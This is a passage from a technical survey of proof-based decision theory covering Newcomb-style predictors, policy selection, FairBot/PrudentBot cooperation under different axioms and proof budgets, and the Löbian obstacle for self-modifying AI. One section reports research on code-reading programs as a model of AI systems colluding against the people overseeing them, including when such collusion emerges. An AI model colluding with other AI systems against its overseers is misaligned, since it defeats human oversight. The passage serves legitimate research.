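6. PA proves this by following the agent's finite computation. Omega finds the proof and fills the box.

The agent gets $1,000,000.

### Case 2: the predictor has ZFC

Now Omega searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent searches PA proofs without limit. Otherwise both programs are as before.

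1. This time Omega's search is finite, so the lemma applies to Omega. ZFC has a short proof that whatever Omega does with the box, PA proves that Omega does it.
2. Suppose Omega fills the box. PA proves that the box is full, and therefore that two boxes pay $1,001,000. The agent finds this in its first search and takes both. It cannot have found a proof that one box pays $1,001,000, since it would have taken one box and received less than PA had proved.
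3. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. PA proves that the box is empty, so it proves that two boxes pay $1,000 and one box pays nothing. The first two searches fail, because acting on any proof they found would again bring less than PA had proved. The third search succeeds, and the agent takes both boxes.
4. The agent takes both boxes either way. Steps 1 to 3 are short in ZFC, so Omega finds a proof that the agent takes both, and leaves the box empty.

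The agent gets $1,000. It would have taken both boxes whatever Omega forecast, so Omega did not need to know its own forecast in advance.

| | Agent's axioms | Agent's search | Predictor's axioms | Predictor's search | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | ZFC | Up to N symbols | PA | Unlimited | Opaque box only | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | PA | Unlimited | ZFC | Up to N symbols | Both boxes | $1,000 |

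### Why the agent wins one case and loses the other

In case 1 the agent does not know what is in the box when it chooses, but it can prove that Omega is reliable, meaning that the contents will match its choice. In case 2 the agent knows what is in the box but cannot prove that the contents match its choice.

In case 2, PA proves that ZFC proves A() = 2. If PA also proved that A() = 2 is true whenever ZFC proves it, then PA would prove A() = 2. Every sentence beginning "if A() = 1" would then have a proof in PA, including "if A() = 1, the agent gets $1,001,000". The agent would find that sentence in its first search and take one box, contrary to what PA had proved. So the agent's search procedure prevents it from accepting Omega's proof.

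Better axioms would not help the agent in case 2. Suppose the agent keeps its unlimited search but uses a sound theory that proves ZFC sound. Omega's search is still finite, so the agent's theory still settles whether the box is full. If the box were full, the agent would prove that two boxes pay $1,001,000 and take both. But Omega fills the box only when ZFC proves that the agent takes one, so ZFC would have proved something false. So the box must be empty, and the agent takes both for $1,000. The only change is that Omega now leaves the box empty because it finds no proof either way.

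To do well, the agent in case 1 therefore needs axioms strong enough to prove the predictor reliable, but it must also be too weak to compute the forecast before choosing.

### The version with oracles

LaVictoire's proofs require N to be "large enough" and rely on estimates of proof lengths. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* presents a version that needs neither, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's.

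This version uses Π1 statements, which claim that every whole number has some property that a machine can check for any given number. "PA is consistent" and "this program never halts" are both examples. PA+Π1 is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom, which in effect gives it a halting oracle. No algorithm can decide which Π1 statements are true, so PA+Π1 is not a formal system in the usual sense.

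By the new lemma, ZFC proves φ ↔ □_{PA+Π1} φ for every sentence φ built from Π1 statements using "and", "or" and "not". The implication from □_{PA+Π1} φ to φ again follows from soundness, since ZFC proves that everything provable in PA+Π1 is true. For the implication from φ to □_{PA+Π1} φ, φ can be rewritten as a list of alternatives, each of which joins some Π1 statements and some denials of Π1 statements. If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. Its Π1 statements are then axioms of PA+Π1. Each of its denials means that some number lacks a property, which PA+Π1 can prove by checking that number.

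The reasoner with ZFC now has a halting oracle, which it uses to check whether ZFC proves a given sentence. "ZFC does not prove this sentence" is a Π1 statement, so a finite number of Π1 statements and negations of Π1 statements determine what the reasoner does, and the lemma applies. The other reasoner has a second-level oracle, which it uses to check whether PA+Π1 proves a given sentence. The proofs of both of LaVictoire's cases still work, with the same payoffs.

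The lemma is now exact, and the argument doesn't depend on proof length or search speed. The two advantages are also easier to compare, because neither theory contains the other. ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, while PA+Π1 has the consistency of ZFC among its axioms, assuming that ZFC is in fact consistent. But nobody could build either reasoner. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* also mentions a fully finite version, in which both sides have proof budgets, one far larger than the other.

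### Is two-boxing a mistake?

One defence of the losing agent is that it has no good reason to trust the predictor. In LaVictoire's case 2, as in Slepnev's model, the agent's theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory would prove anything about the agent, and the agent should not give up $1,000 to influence a prediction made that way.

The oracle version weakens this defence by showing that ignorance about the predictor can't be the whole explanation. There, the agent in case 2 takes both boxes even though it has the consistency of ZFC as an axiom. Soundness is a stronger assumption, since a consistent theory may still prove false sentences, but an agent that can compute the forecast takes both boxes even if it can prove ZFC sound.

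PA proves that if the agent in case 2 takes one box, it gets $0, and does not prove that if it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000. The first statement is true because the box is empty, but it is terrible advice. If we replaced the agent with a program that simply outputs 1, Omega would easily prove that this program takes one box, and would fill the box.

Other critics object to the problem itself. No decision procedure can do well at everything, since someone could always design a problem that pays only agents who choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. Defenders of Newcomb's problem say that it is different because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how it decides. This defense does not work for "Agent simulates predictor". If two programs both take one box, but one of them decides through a vast computation that the predictor cannot follow,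 only the program whose reasoning the predictor can follow gets the money. Slepnev has described three classes of problems that are fair to UDT: games with a single player, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. He agreed that "Agent simulates predictor" does not seem fair in spirit, and it does not translate into any of the three.

The objection is strongest for very weak predictors. Suppose a one-line program always leaves the box empty, and a comment in its source code says it does so because it knows the agent will take both. No agent should respond to this program by taking only one box. Some predictors are evidently too weak to justify taking one box, but it is hard to say where the threshold lies.

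Taylor has suggested making the problem fair by using a long series of such games, in which the later players have enough computation to work out what happened in all the earlier ones. A predictor that learns from this record will eventually predict any agent that behaves consistently, whatever its source code, so only the agent's policy matters. This works because it replaces the predictor with one that learns. If the predictor only analyses source code and ignores what agents have done, an agent that learns from experience will settle on taking both boxes.

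One reason to take the problem seriously is that people do bargain like this. Someone who cannot simulate a cleverer opponent can still reason that the opponent will foresee a stubborn demand and give in to it. The fairness objection also seems weak against LaVictoire's Omega, which does respond to the agent. Omega fills the box for any program it can prove takes one box, and the agent in case 2 could have been such a program.

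### Deciding before computing too much

Vladimir Nesov suggested early on that the agent should decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what it will do. Slepnev did not know how to formalise this in general, but he proved some results about a simpler problem in which the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes the agent takes both boxes if the program has not finished by then.

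An agent with a halting oracle solves this problem if N is large enough. The oracle does all the hard computation instantly, so the agent can prove that it will finish in time.

Without an oracle, the agent can fail because it takes too long to find out that it must decide quickly. Suppose N is a random number with 40 binary digits. Any proof about the problem must quote the predictor's program, which contains those 40 digits. Searching through all texts of that length takes about 2^40 steps, which is more than N, so the predictor stops before the agent finds the proof. The agent succeeds if N is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponentials. It can then find a proof that takes its own running time into account, and finish well before the predictor stops.

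A more general remedy is to decide early how to use later knowledge. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, worked this out using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. An agent with time to run the inductor for n steps pauses after f(n) steps, a much smaller number such as log n. It then chooses a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's final probabilities as input and outputs an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff according to the early probabilities, runs the inductor for the remaining steps, and takes the action the policy outputs.

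In this setting, only how long each side runs matters, because a logical inductor with enough running time learns to trust stronger proof systems. For example, the agent might choose its policy after 100 steps and continue to 1,000,000, while the predictor stops after 10,000. The agent can compute the forecast exactly by the end, but it could not when it chose its policy, and the predictor has enough time to reproduce that choice. Policies that take one box therefore had the higher expected payoff, so the agent chose one and keeps to it after learning that the box is full.

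The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor decides what to put in the opaque box. If the predictor fills it whenever it considers one-boxing at least 95% likely, the agent should take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes the rest of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the opaque box is proportional to the predictor's confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent should always take one box.

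Choosing a policy is more robust than stopping early. Suppose the agent gets nothing unless it first outputs a complete simulation of the predictor. An agent that avoids temptation by not simulating the predictor would get nothing, whereas an agent that chooses a policy can decide in advance to produce the simulation and still take one box.

Demski also considers a creator who wants an agent that plants flowers. The creator gives the agent some arbitrary goal, examines its code, and runs it only if the code shows that it will plant them. Planting flowers sets back the agent's goal, but less than never existing would. An agent that already knows it exists sees no reason to plant any. To plant them, it must choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. This may be impossible if its axioms describe the agent itself, or if it receives sensory data from the start.

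### What early policies leave unsolved

Some problems defeat policy selection however early the agent chooses. In Demski's Troll Bridge, staying put pays 5 and crossing a bridge pays 10, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only as an experiment, and the payoff is then 0. The agent has to experiment occasionally, choosing a policy at random, or it would never learn about policies that it wrongly considers bad. The argument that it will refuse to cross uses Löb's theorem:

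1. Suppose that by the time it chooses a policy, the agent has a proof that crossing pays 0.
2. Suppose that it crosses anyway. It did not cross because it thought crossing was best, since the proof rules that out. So it was experimenting, the troll blew up the bridge, and crossing paid 0.
3. This shows that if there is a proof that crossing pays 0, then crossing does pay 0. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing pays 0.

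From then on, the agent crosses only as an experiment. A slower-growing function f only delays the discovery of this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. Christiano proposed testing it on a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wants to cross. Demski expected this trader to go broke once the proof appeared, but agreed that somebody should check.

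In "agent simulates predictor", f is hard to choose. If the agent chooses its policy too late, it already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. If it chooses too early, its probabilities are close to nonsense, and it may commit to a foolish policy. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for finding the right moment. The method's guarantees hold only as n goes to infinity, and the slower f grows, the longer the agent takes to reach sensible policies.

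If the other side is also an agent and both gain by committing first, each has a reason to choose before the other does, and so to choose knowing less.

Years later, Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that an even earlier stage of the inductor could decide how to use the early stage. Demski preferred to look for a method that respects human intuitions about which information an agent should ignore when it chooses a policy. An agent could hand control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or forfeit valuable cooperation if it ignores too little. Martín Soto replied to Ngo that adding stages doesn't remove the trade-off, because each added stage gives more protection against learning too much but leaves more of the decision to a stage that knows very little. Soto concluded that the problem has no general solution, since an agent would have to know in advance which information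 it was better off without. That seems right as an objection to a universal formula for f, but some choice of f might still work well for the predictors an agent is likely to meet.

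## Proofs about cooperation between programs with different axioms or search limits

In "agent simulates predictor", the agent loses $999,000 because it can calculate what the predictor does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code, each program is both agent and predictor. Two FairBots with unlimited search still cooperate if one is stronger than the other, even if their axioms contradict each other. A difference in strength starts to matter when one program has to prove that the other's search will fail.

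### FairBots with different axioms

Barasz and colleagues first define a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA without limit. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem to show that when this FairBot plays its own copy, both searches succeed, although it also looks possible for both to fail.

Now let one FairBot search for proofs in a theory S and the other in a theory T, where S and T each prove everything that PA proves. Let A be the sentence "the FairBot with S cooperates" and B the sentence "the FairBot with T cooperates". By definition, A is equivalent to □_S B, and B is equivalent to □_T A. Barasz and colleagues state in a remark that such programs cooperate. Written out, the argument is:

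1. Suppose PA proves A ∧ B. Then PA proves A, and PA proves B.
2. S and T contain PA, so S proves B and T proves A.
3. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. So A ∧ B is true.
4. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Since S and T contain PA, both programs find the proofs they are looking for.

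The argument does not require S to prove that T is consistent, or T to prove that S is. Its assumptions are much weaker than those an agent would need to trust everything a successor proves. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

The false axiom does hurt the program that has it. Consider an opponent that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. It defects, because PA is consistent. But the theory with the false axiom proves that this opponent cooperates, so a FairBot using that theory cooperates and gets 0. A FairBot with PA+1 defects against the same opponent and gets 1. A FairBot can't be exploited if its own theory is sound, whatever theory its opponent uses.

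### Three programs with three theories

The same argument covers three FairBots, each of which searches its own theory for a proof that the other two cooperate. Andrew Critch found a different route to group cooperation, which rests on a lemma of James Payor:

> If a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

The proof is shorter than that of Löb's theorem:

1. The sentence x → (□x → x) is true by logic alone.
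2. By P1 and P2, the theory proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. Together with the assumption, this gives □x → x.
4. By P1, the theory proves □(□x → x).
5. The assumption then gives x.

Because the proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor P3, it also applies to a box that combines several theories. Suppose three programs use theories that all extend PA. Let E be the statement that all three programs cooperate, and let □_E φ mean that each theory proves φ. This combined box satisfies P1 and P2. Each program cooperates if its own theory proves □_E E → E, meaning that if all three theories prove that all three programs cooperate, then they do. PA then proves □_E(□_E E → E) → E. Payor's lemma gives E, so all three programs cooperate, whichever extensions of PA they use.

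It follows from the definitions that this rule has a weakness FairBot lacks. The sentence □_E E → E is also true whenever one of the three theories fails to prove E. Suppose the first program uses PA+1, the second uses PA, and the third always defects. All the theories can then refute E. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA does not prove E, and hence that □_E E → E. The first program therefore cooperates and is exploited by the defector. The second program defects because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and the first would also have defected if it had used PA.

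Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes several related rules. In one, a group leaves the decision to a single process that every member can verify. This simplifies the logic, but Payor warns that it risks manipulation if the members do not verify the process reliably. Payor had hoped to avoid Löb's theorem, but found that the same construction yields a proof of it.

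### PrudentBot and the consistency of its opponent's theory

FairBot gives up a point against a program that always cooperates, since it cooperates for 2 where it could defect for 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect that point. PrudentBot cooperates only if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

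A program that always cooperates also cooperates with the defector, so it fails PrudentBot's test and PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes the test because it searches for a proof that the defector cooperates, finds none, and defects. PA never proves that such a search fails, but PA+1 does, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves this. PrudentBot's other requirement is that PA prove the opponent's cooperation. This is the same rule FairBot uses, and Löb's theorem again produces mutual cooperation. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way. If PrudentBot also used PA for the defector test, it would defect against its own copy.

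PA+1 is strong enough for opponents that search PA proofs. Barasz and colleagues remark that a higher theory PA+n would widen the circle of partners at no cost in safety, because PrudentBot's protection against exploitation comes entirely from the PA proof that the opponent cooperates. Their remark concerns the PA+n theories, but the reasoning extends to a FairBot that uses ZFC:

1. To cooperate, PrudentBot needs a PA+1 proof that this FairBot defects against an unconditional defector. In other words, PA+1 must prove that ZFC does not prove "the defector cooperates".
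2. A theory that fails to prove even one sentence is consistent. So PA+1 would prove that ZFC is consistent.
3. ZFC proves everything that PA+1 proves. So ZFC would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, would be inconsistent.
4. If ZFC is consistent, PA+1 therefore has no such proof, and PrudentBot defects.
5. If ZFC is also sound, it does not prove that PrudentBot cooperates, so FairBot defects too.

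Each program gets 1. FairBot would have received 2 with PA in place of ZFC. In general, the theory in PrudentBot's defector test must prove the consistency of the theory that FairBot searches. The table applies this rule to several pairs, with PrudentBot always using PA to prove that the opponent cooperates with it.

| FairBot's theory | Defector test in PA+1 | Defector test in PA+2 | Defector test in ZFC | Defector test in ZFC plus "ZFC is consistent" |
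|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PA+1 | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| ZFC | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against a defector. An opponent can fail this test without having any axioms beyond PA. A comment on the post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program cooperates with its own copy, and nobody can exploit it because PA is sound. PrudentBot still defects against it. To show that the program defects against a defector, PA+1 would have to prove that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. That is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. A roundabout decision rule can therefore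 prevent the proof PrudentBot needs, just as strong axioms can.

### A program with a weak theory and a strong one

PrudentBot decides partly by considering a match that is not taking place. *yet more modal combat* objects that a real opponent might notice something odd about such a hypothetical match and respond to the oddity. The post proposes a program that considers only the actual match but uses two theories, a weak one W and a strong one S, for example PA and PA+1:

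1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, defect.
2. Otherwise, if S proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

One commenter named the program EsotericBot, since it cooperates only with programs that cooperate "but not obviously". Against an unconditional cooperator, W proves that the opponent cooperates, so EsotericBot defects and gets 3. Two EsotericBots cooperate if their theories are sound and each one's S can prove that the other's W search fails. Both W searches do fail, because a program whose W search succeeded would defect against a cooperating partner, and the partner cooperates only if it has a sound proof that it will get cooperation in return. Once the W searches have failed, the two programs behave like FairBots.

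Ordinary FairBots do worse against EsotericBot. Another comment points out that if EsotericBot's W is PA and the FairBot also uses PA, both defect, because PA cannot prove that EsotericBot's proof search in W fails. The commenter who named EsotericBot generalised this to say that a FairBot with theory T can reach mutual cooperation with EsotericBot only if T proves that W is consistent.

That condition makes it sound as though a FairBot with PA+1 would succeed against an EsotericBot whose W is PA. It does not, and neither does a FairBot with any other sound theory:

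1. Suppose the FairBot finds a proof in T that EsotericBot cooperates. The FairBot then cooperates.
2. The proof is a finite text, so W can verify by calculation that the FairBot finds it. W therefore proves that the FairBot cooperates.
3. EsotericBot then defects, so T has proved something false.

If T is sound, the FairBot finds no such proof, and both programs defect. Adding axioms to the FairBot cannot help, because every successful proof search leaves a record that even a very weak theory can check. Two EsotericBots avoid the problem because their cooperation also depends on a search that fails, and W cannot confirm that failure by calculation.

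The post also suggests a version in which W and S stand for the same theory with a small and a large proof budget. The large budget must be enough to check every text that fits within the small one. The argument against FairBots then fails at step 2, since the FairBot's proof may be too long for the small search to verify. In this match, limiting W's search can block the argument, although no strengthening of the FairBot's axioms could.

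### FairBots with a limited search

An unlimited proof search needs a halting oracle, so none of the programs above could run on a real computer. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other to move first, which suggests that both would run out of proofs and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them at first either gave the wrong answer or defended the right one with an invalid argument.

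For large k, the two copies cooperate. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem with proof lengths:

> Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) holds for every k, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols PA needs for P3, that is, to prove that a given proof exists. If that number is proportional to the length of the given proof, as Critch expected for practical theorem provers, f only has to grow faster than log k.

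The proof follows the same steps as the proof of Löb's theorem, with a length limit on every box. The diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) equivalent to □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. PA then has one proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for every k above some bound. Substituting a particular k into this result adds about log k symbols. For large k, ψ(k) therefore has a proof shorter than g(k), and p(k) follows.

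To apply the theorem to FairBot_k, let p(k) say that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate. PA can prove this for every k, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k, and the two copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

Critch also considered FairBots with different budgets m and n. Any sentence about the opponent has to include the opponent's budget, so if m is 1,000 and n has a million digits, the program with budget m cannot write even one such sentence within its limit. Critch therefore adds an allowance to each program's budget that grows with the length of the opponent's source code. The two programs then cooperate whenever m and n both exceed a fixed threshold, however far apart m and n are.

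Critch's theorem does not give the size of the threshold. Levine mentions a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument and lists finding an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot_k as an open problem. So nobody yet knows whether a budget of a million symbols is enough for them to cooperate.

### When a program must prove that a search failed

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of reasoning in the proof assistant Lean. They fixed a concrete theory, PA with names for the two actions, and proved the outcomes of matches. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of which Claude models wrote over two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove the bounded form of P3. Critch had assumed a bound proportional to proof length, whereas Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of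 degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies P3 only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

Their twelve main programs form 78 pairs, counting each program's match with its own copy, and both players in a match have the same budget k. They determined the outcome of 69 pairs, including FairBot_k against CupodBot, which had been an open problem. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In their theory, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot_k into CupodBot, so their searches succeed or fail together and the programs always choose opposite actions. Since FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, it must defect. It gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, although they have the same axioms and budget, because FairBot_k defects when its search fails and CupodBot cooperates.

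The other nine pairs depend on whether a program can prove, within its own budget, that a search of the same size fails. This is not always possible. For example, a program called AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

1. Suppose such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so the theory has proved something false. Since the theory is sound, no such proof exists.
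2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. So "AntiBot defects" is true because the search fails, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

FairBot_k has the same difficulty with an opponent that searches all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof of a certain false sentence, and cooperates unless it finds one. A sound theory does not prove false sentences, so the search fails and the opponent cooperates. FairBot_k cooperates only if it finds a proof, also of at most k symbols, that this search fails. If such a proof exists, both programs get 2. Otherwise FairBot_k defects and gets 3, and its opponent gets 0.

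Duclaux and colleagues showed that if such a proof fits, the theory can also prove in about k symbols that it contains no contradiction of about k symbols. They call the question of whether it can do so the bounded consistency problem. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák proved that ruling out contradictions of up to n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols, but this bound is too low to settle the problem. Pudlák also proved upper bounds that are polynomial in n for PA and ZFC and proportional to n for some other systems. Even a proof of 5n symbols would be too long for FairBot_k, so these results leave the nine pairs undecided.

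The bounded consistency problem also affects PrudentBot. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) whether a computationally bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one that limits both of its proof searches to k symbols. It defects against an unconditional cooperator, as it should, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with FairBot_k or even with its own copy. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters", but giving every search the same limit may not be the right choice.

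The uncertainty made little difference in one simulation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation under the assumption that proofs of failure do not fit within the budget, and 95.9% did under the assumption that they do.

Knowledge of the opponent mattered more. The researchers replaced the opponent's source code with a signal that left some doubt about which program it was. When programs cooperated only if they put at least 80% probability on opponents that deserved cooperation, full cooperation became possible once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty, but at 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. For Duclaux and colleagues, who are concerned with AI systems that might collude against the people overseeing them, cooperation is the bad outcome.

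### What a larger budget or an extra axiom can certify

A program with an exponentially larger search limit can always prove by exhaustive checking that a smaller search fails. For consistency, another method gives much shorter proofs. The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to show that every line of every proof is true. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical formulas, but it can define truth for formulas of limited complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols. The resulting consistency proof has length polynomial in n, which is Pudlák's bound.

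The same method can prove that a bounded search will find no proof of a sentence that has a short disproof, since a proof of the sentence would lead to a contradiction only slightly longer. "The defector cooperates" is such a sentence, so a PrudentBot can prove that FairBot_k defects against a defector if PrudentBot's budget for this test is a suitable polynomial in k. FairBot_k only needs a short general proof that this longer proof exists for every k, so the two programs should cooperate once k is large.

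A FairBot with a very large search budget m, however, can lose PrudentBot's cooperation, just as one that uses ZFC can. Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound implies that PrudentBot needs roughly m^ε symbols or more to prove that this FairBot's search fails. If this exceeds PrudentBot's budget, both programs defect.

PrudentBot can also shorten its proofs by adding an axiom, a speed-up that Gödel noted. For any k, PA+1 needs only about log k symbols to prove that PA has no contradiction of up to k symbols. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses the same comparison to derive Gödel's second theorem. If a theory proved its own consistency, then for any k it could prove in about log k symbols that it has no contradiction of up to k symbols, which the lower bound on the length of such proofs rules out.

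Duclaux and colleagues write that once proofs have budgets, a program can move only to a larger budget, not to a stronger system. That is true of their programs, which all share one theory. But a bounded PrudentBot could still run its defector test in PA+1, as the original PrudentBot does. It would then need only about log k symbols to prove that FairBot_k defects against a defector, and the bounded consistency problem would not arise in that match.

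A FairBot that searches ZFC proofs of up to m symbols is harder to certify. A PrudentBot that has only PA but an exponentially larger search limit can prove that this FairBot defects against a defector by checking every possible text of up to m symbols. The FairBot would still have to prove, within its own m symbols, that PrudentBot's test succeeds, which raises the bounded consistency problem again.

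If Pudlák's conjecture is true, no polynomial search limit is high enough when the opponent's theory proves the consistency of the agent's own theory. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) discusses the closest case, in which a theory has to certify the theory obtained by adding its own consistency as an axiom. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only a theory weaker than PA. If such conjectures are true, any proof we could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she might still think it worthwhile to search for a longer contradiction.

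However, some axioms can be added to a theory without making its consistency hard to certify, even when a much stronger theory cannot prove them. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem of Pavel Hrubeš about a broad class of theories S. For any stronger theory T, there is a true sentence that T does not prove but that can be added to S with S still able to prove, in length polynomial in n, that the enlarged theory has no proof of a contradiction of up to n symbols.

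### Programs that simulate instead of proving

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot immediately cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The random cooperation keeps two of these programs from simulating each other forever. Their chain of nested simulations ends after 1/ε levels on average, or ten levels if ε is 0.1.

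Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that this program also cooperates with FairBots that search for proofs:

1. If FairBot cooperates, the simulator cooperates too, either at random or by copying. PA proves this from the simulator's code.
2. If PA proves that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates. PA proves this from FairBot's code.
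3. So PA proves that if it proves the simulator's cooperation, the simulator cooperates. By Löb's theorem, the simulator cooperates, and therefore FairBot does too.

The argument also works if FairBot uses ZFC or any other theory that contains PA. With the payoffs used here, neither side gains by defecting if ε is below one half, because a defector gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages less than 2.

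PrudentBot needs a small change because the simulator cooperates with probability ε even against an unconditional defector. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against the defector with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the simulator exactly when θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.9, both programs cooperate. If θ is 0.95 instead, PrudentBot defects and the simulator cooperates one time in ten, so PrudentBot's average payoff is 1.2 and the simulator's is 0.9.

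The simulator passes PrudentBot's test more easily than many FairBots do, because its behaviour against a defector follows from a short calculation that PA can carry out without assuming that any theory is consistent. PrudentBot can therefore cooperate with a program that proves nothing while refusing to cooperate with a FairBot that uses ZFC.

Simulation requires computing time instead of axioms. Oesterheld's proofs ignore limits on proof length, but to simulate FairBot_k, a program has to run FairBot_k's entire search, which can cover exponentially many candidate proofs. Unless its random draw makes it cooperate immediately, the simulator needs at least as much computing time as its opponent, and using that time may lower a player's payoff.

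## Proofs about which reasoner can trust which

Two FairBots can cooperate even if neither program's theory proves that the other's theory is consistent, because each program finds a proof of what the other will do. Delegation is harder because a reasoner that hands over work has to decide whether to rely on another system's conclusions before that system has reached them.

### Trust as a theorem

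We say a theory T trusts a theory U about a sentence φ if T proves □_U φ → φ, which means that if U proves φ, then φ is true. T trusts U in general if T proves this for every arithmetical sentence φ. ZFC trusts PA in this sense.

General trust requires more than a consistency proof. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, but it does not trust PA about the sentence "PA is inconsistent". To do so, it would have to prove that if PA proves the sentence, then the sentence is true. Since PA+1 refutes the sentence, it would also have to prove that PA does not prove it, and one of PrudentBot's matches showed that PA+1 cannot prove this. PA+1 does trust PA about every Π1 sentence, meaning a claim that all whole numbers pass some mechanical check. If PA proved a false Π1 sentence, it could also refute that sentence by checking a number that fails, so PA would be inconsistent.

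By Löb's theorem, a theory that trusted itself in general would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Nor can a theory usefully trust a stronger one that contains it:

1. Suppose T proves that every axiom of T is also an axiom of U. Then T proves □_T φ → □_U φ.
2. Suppose T trusts U about φ, so that T proves □_U φ → φ.
3. Combining the two, T proves □_T φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ.

So T trusts U only about sentences that T proves without U's help.

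Two theories cannot prove each other consistent either. Suppose T proves that U is consistent, and U proves that T is. T can prove by calculation that U has this proof. Since T also proves that U is consistent, and "T is consistent" is a Π1 sentence, T would then prove its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, point out that the same argument rules out longer circles.

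None of this makes it irrational to trust one's own reasoning. Someone who accepts PA can add "whatever PA proves is true" as a set of new axioms. The result is a stronger theory, but it does not prove the same thing about its own theorems.

### A parent that has to approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what these limits mean for an AI that builds new versions of itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as tiling itself if it creates similar or slightly better agents that then do the same. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* broadens the underlying question to when one intelligence can trust another.

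In the basic example, a parent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. Building a child is an action too. The child follows the same rule, so the parent knows that

- if the child takes action a, the child's theory proves that a is safe.

To approve the child, the parent has to prove that

- if the child takes action a, then a is safe.

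To get from one statement to the other, the parent's theory must trust the child's theory about safety.

The parent would not need to trust the child if it worked out exactly what the child would do and proved each action safe. But a parent that has to do all the child's thinking first has little reason to build a cleverer child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about the child's actions in general terms, without predicting each one. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and such reasoning is known as Vingean reflection.

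Now suppose parent and child both use PA. The parent then faces the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves this action safe, then it is safe" only if PA already proves the action safe. The parent could therefore approve the child only if it could prove in advance that every action open to the child is safe, which would make the child's own proofs unnecessary.

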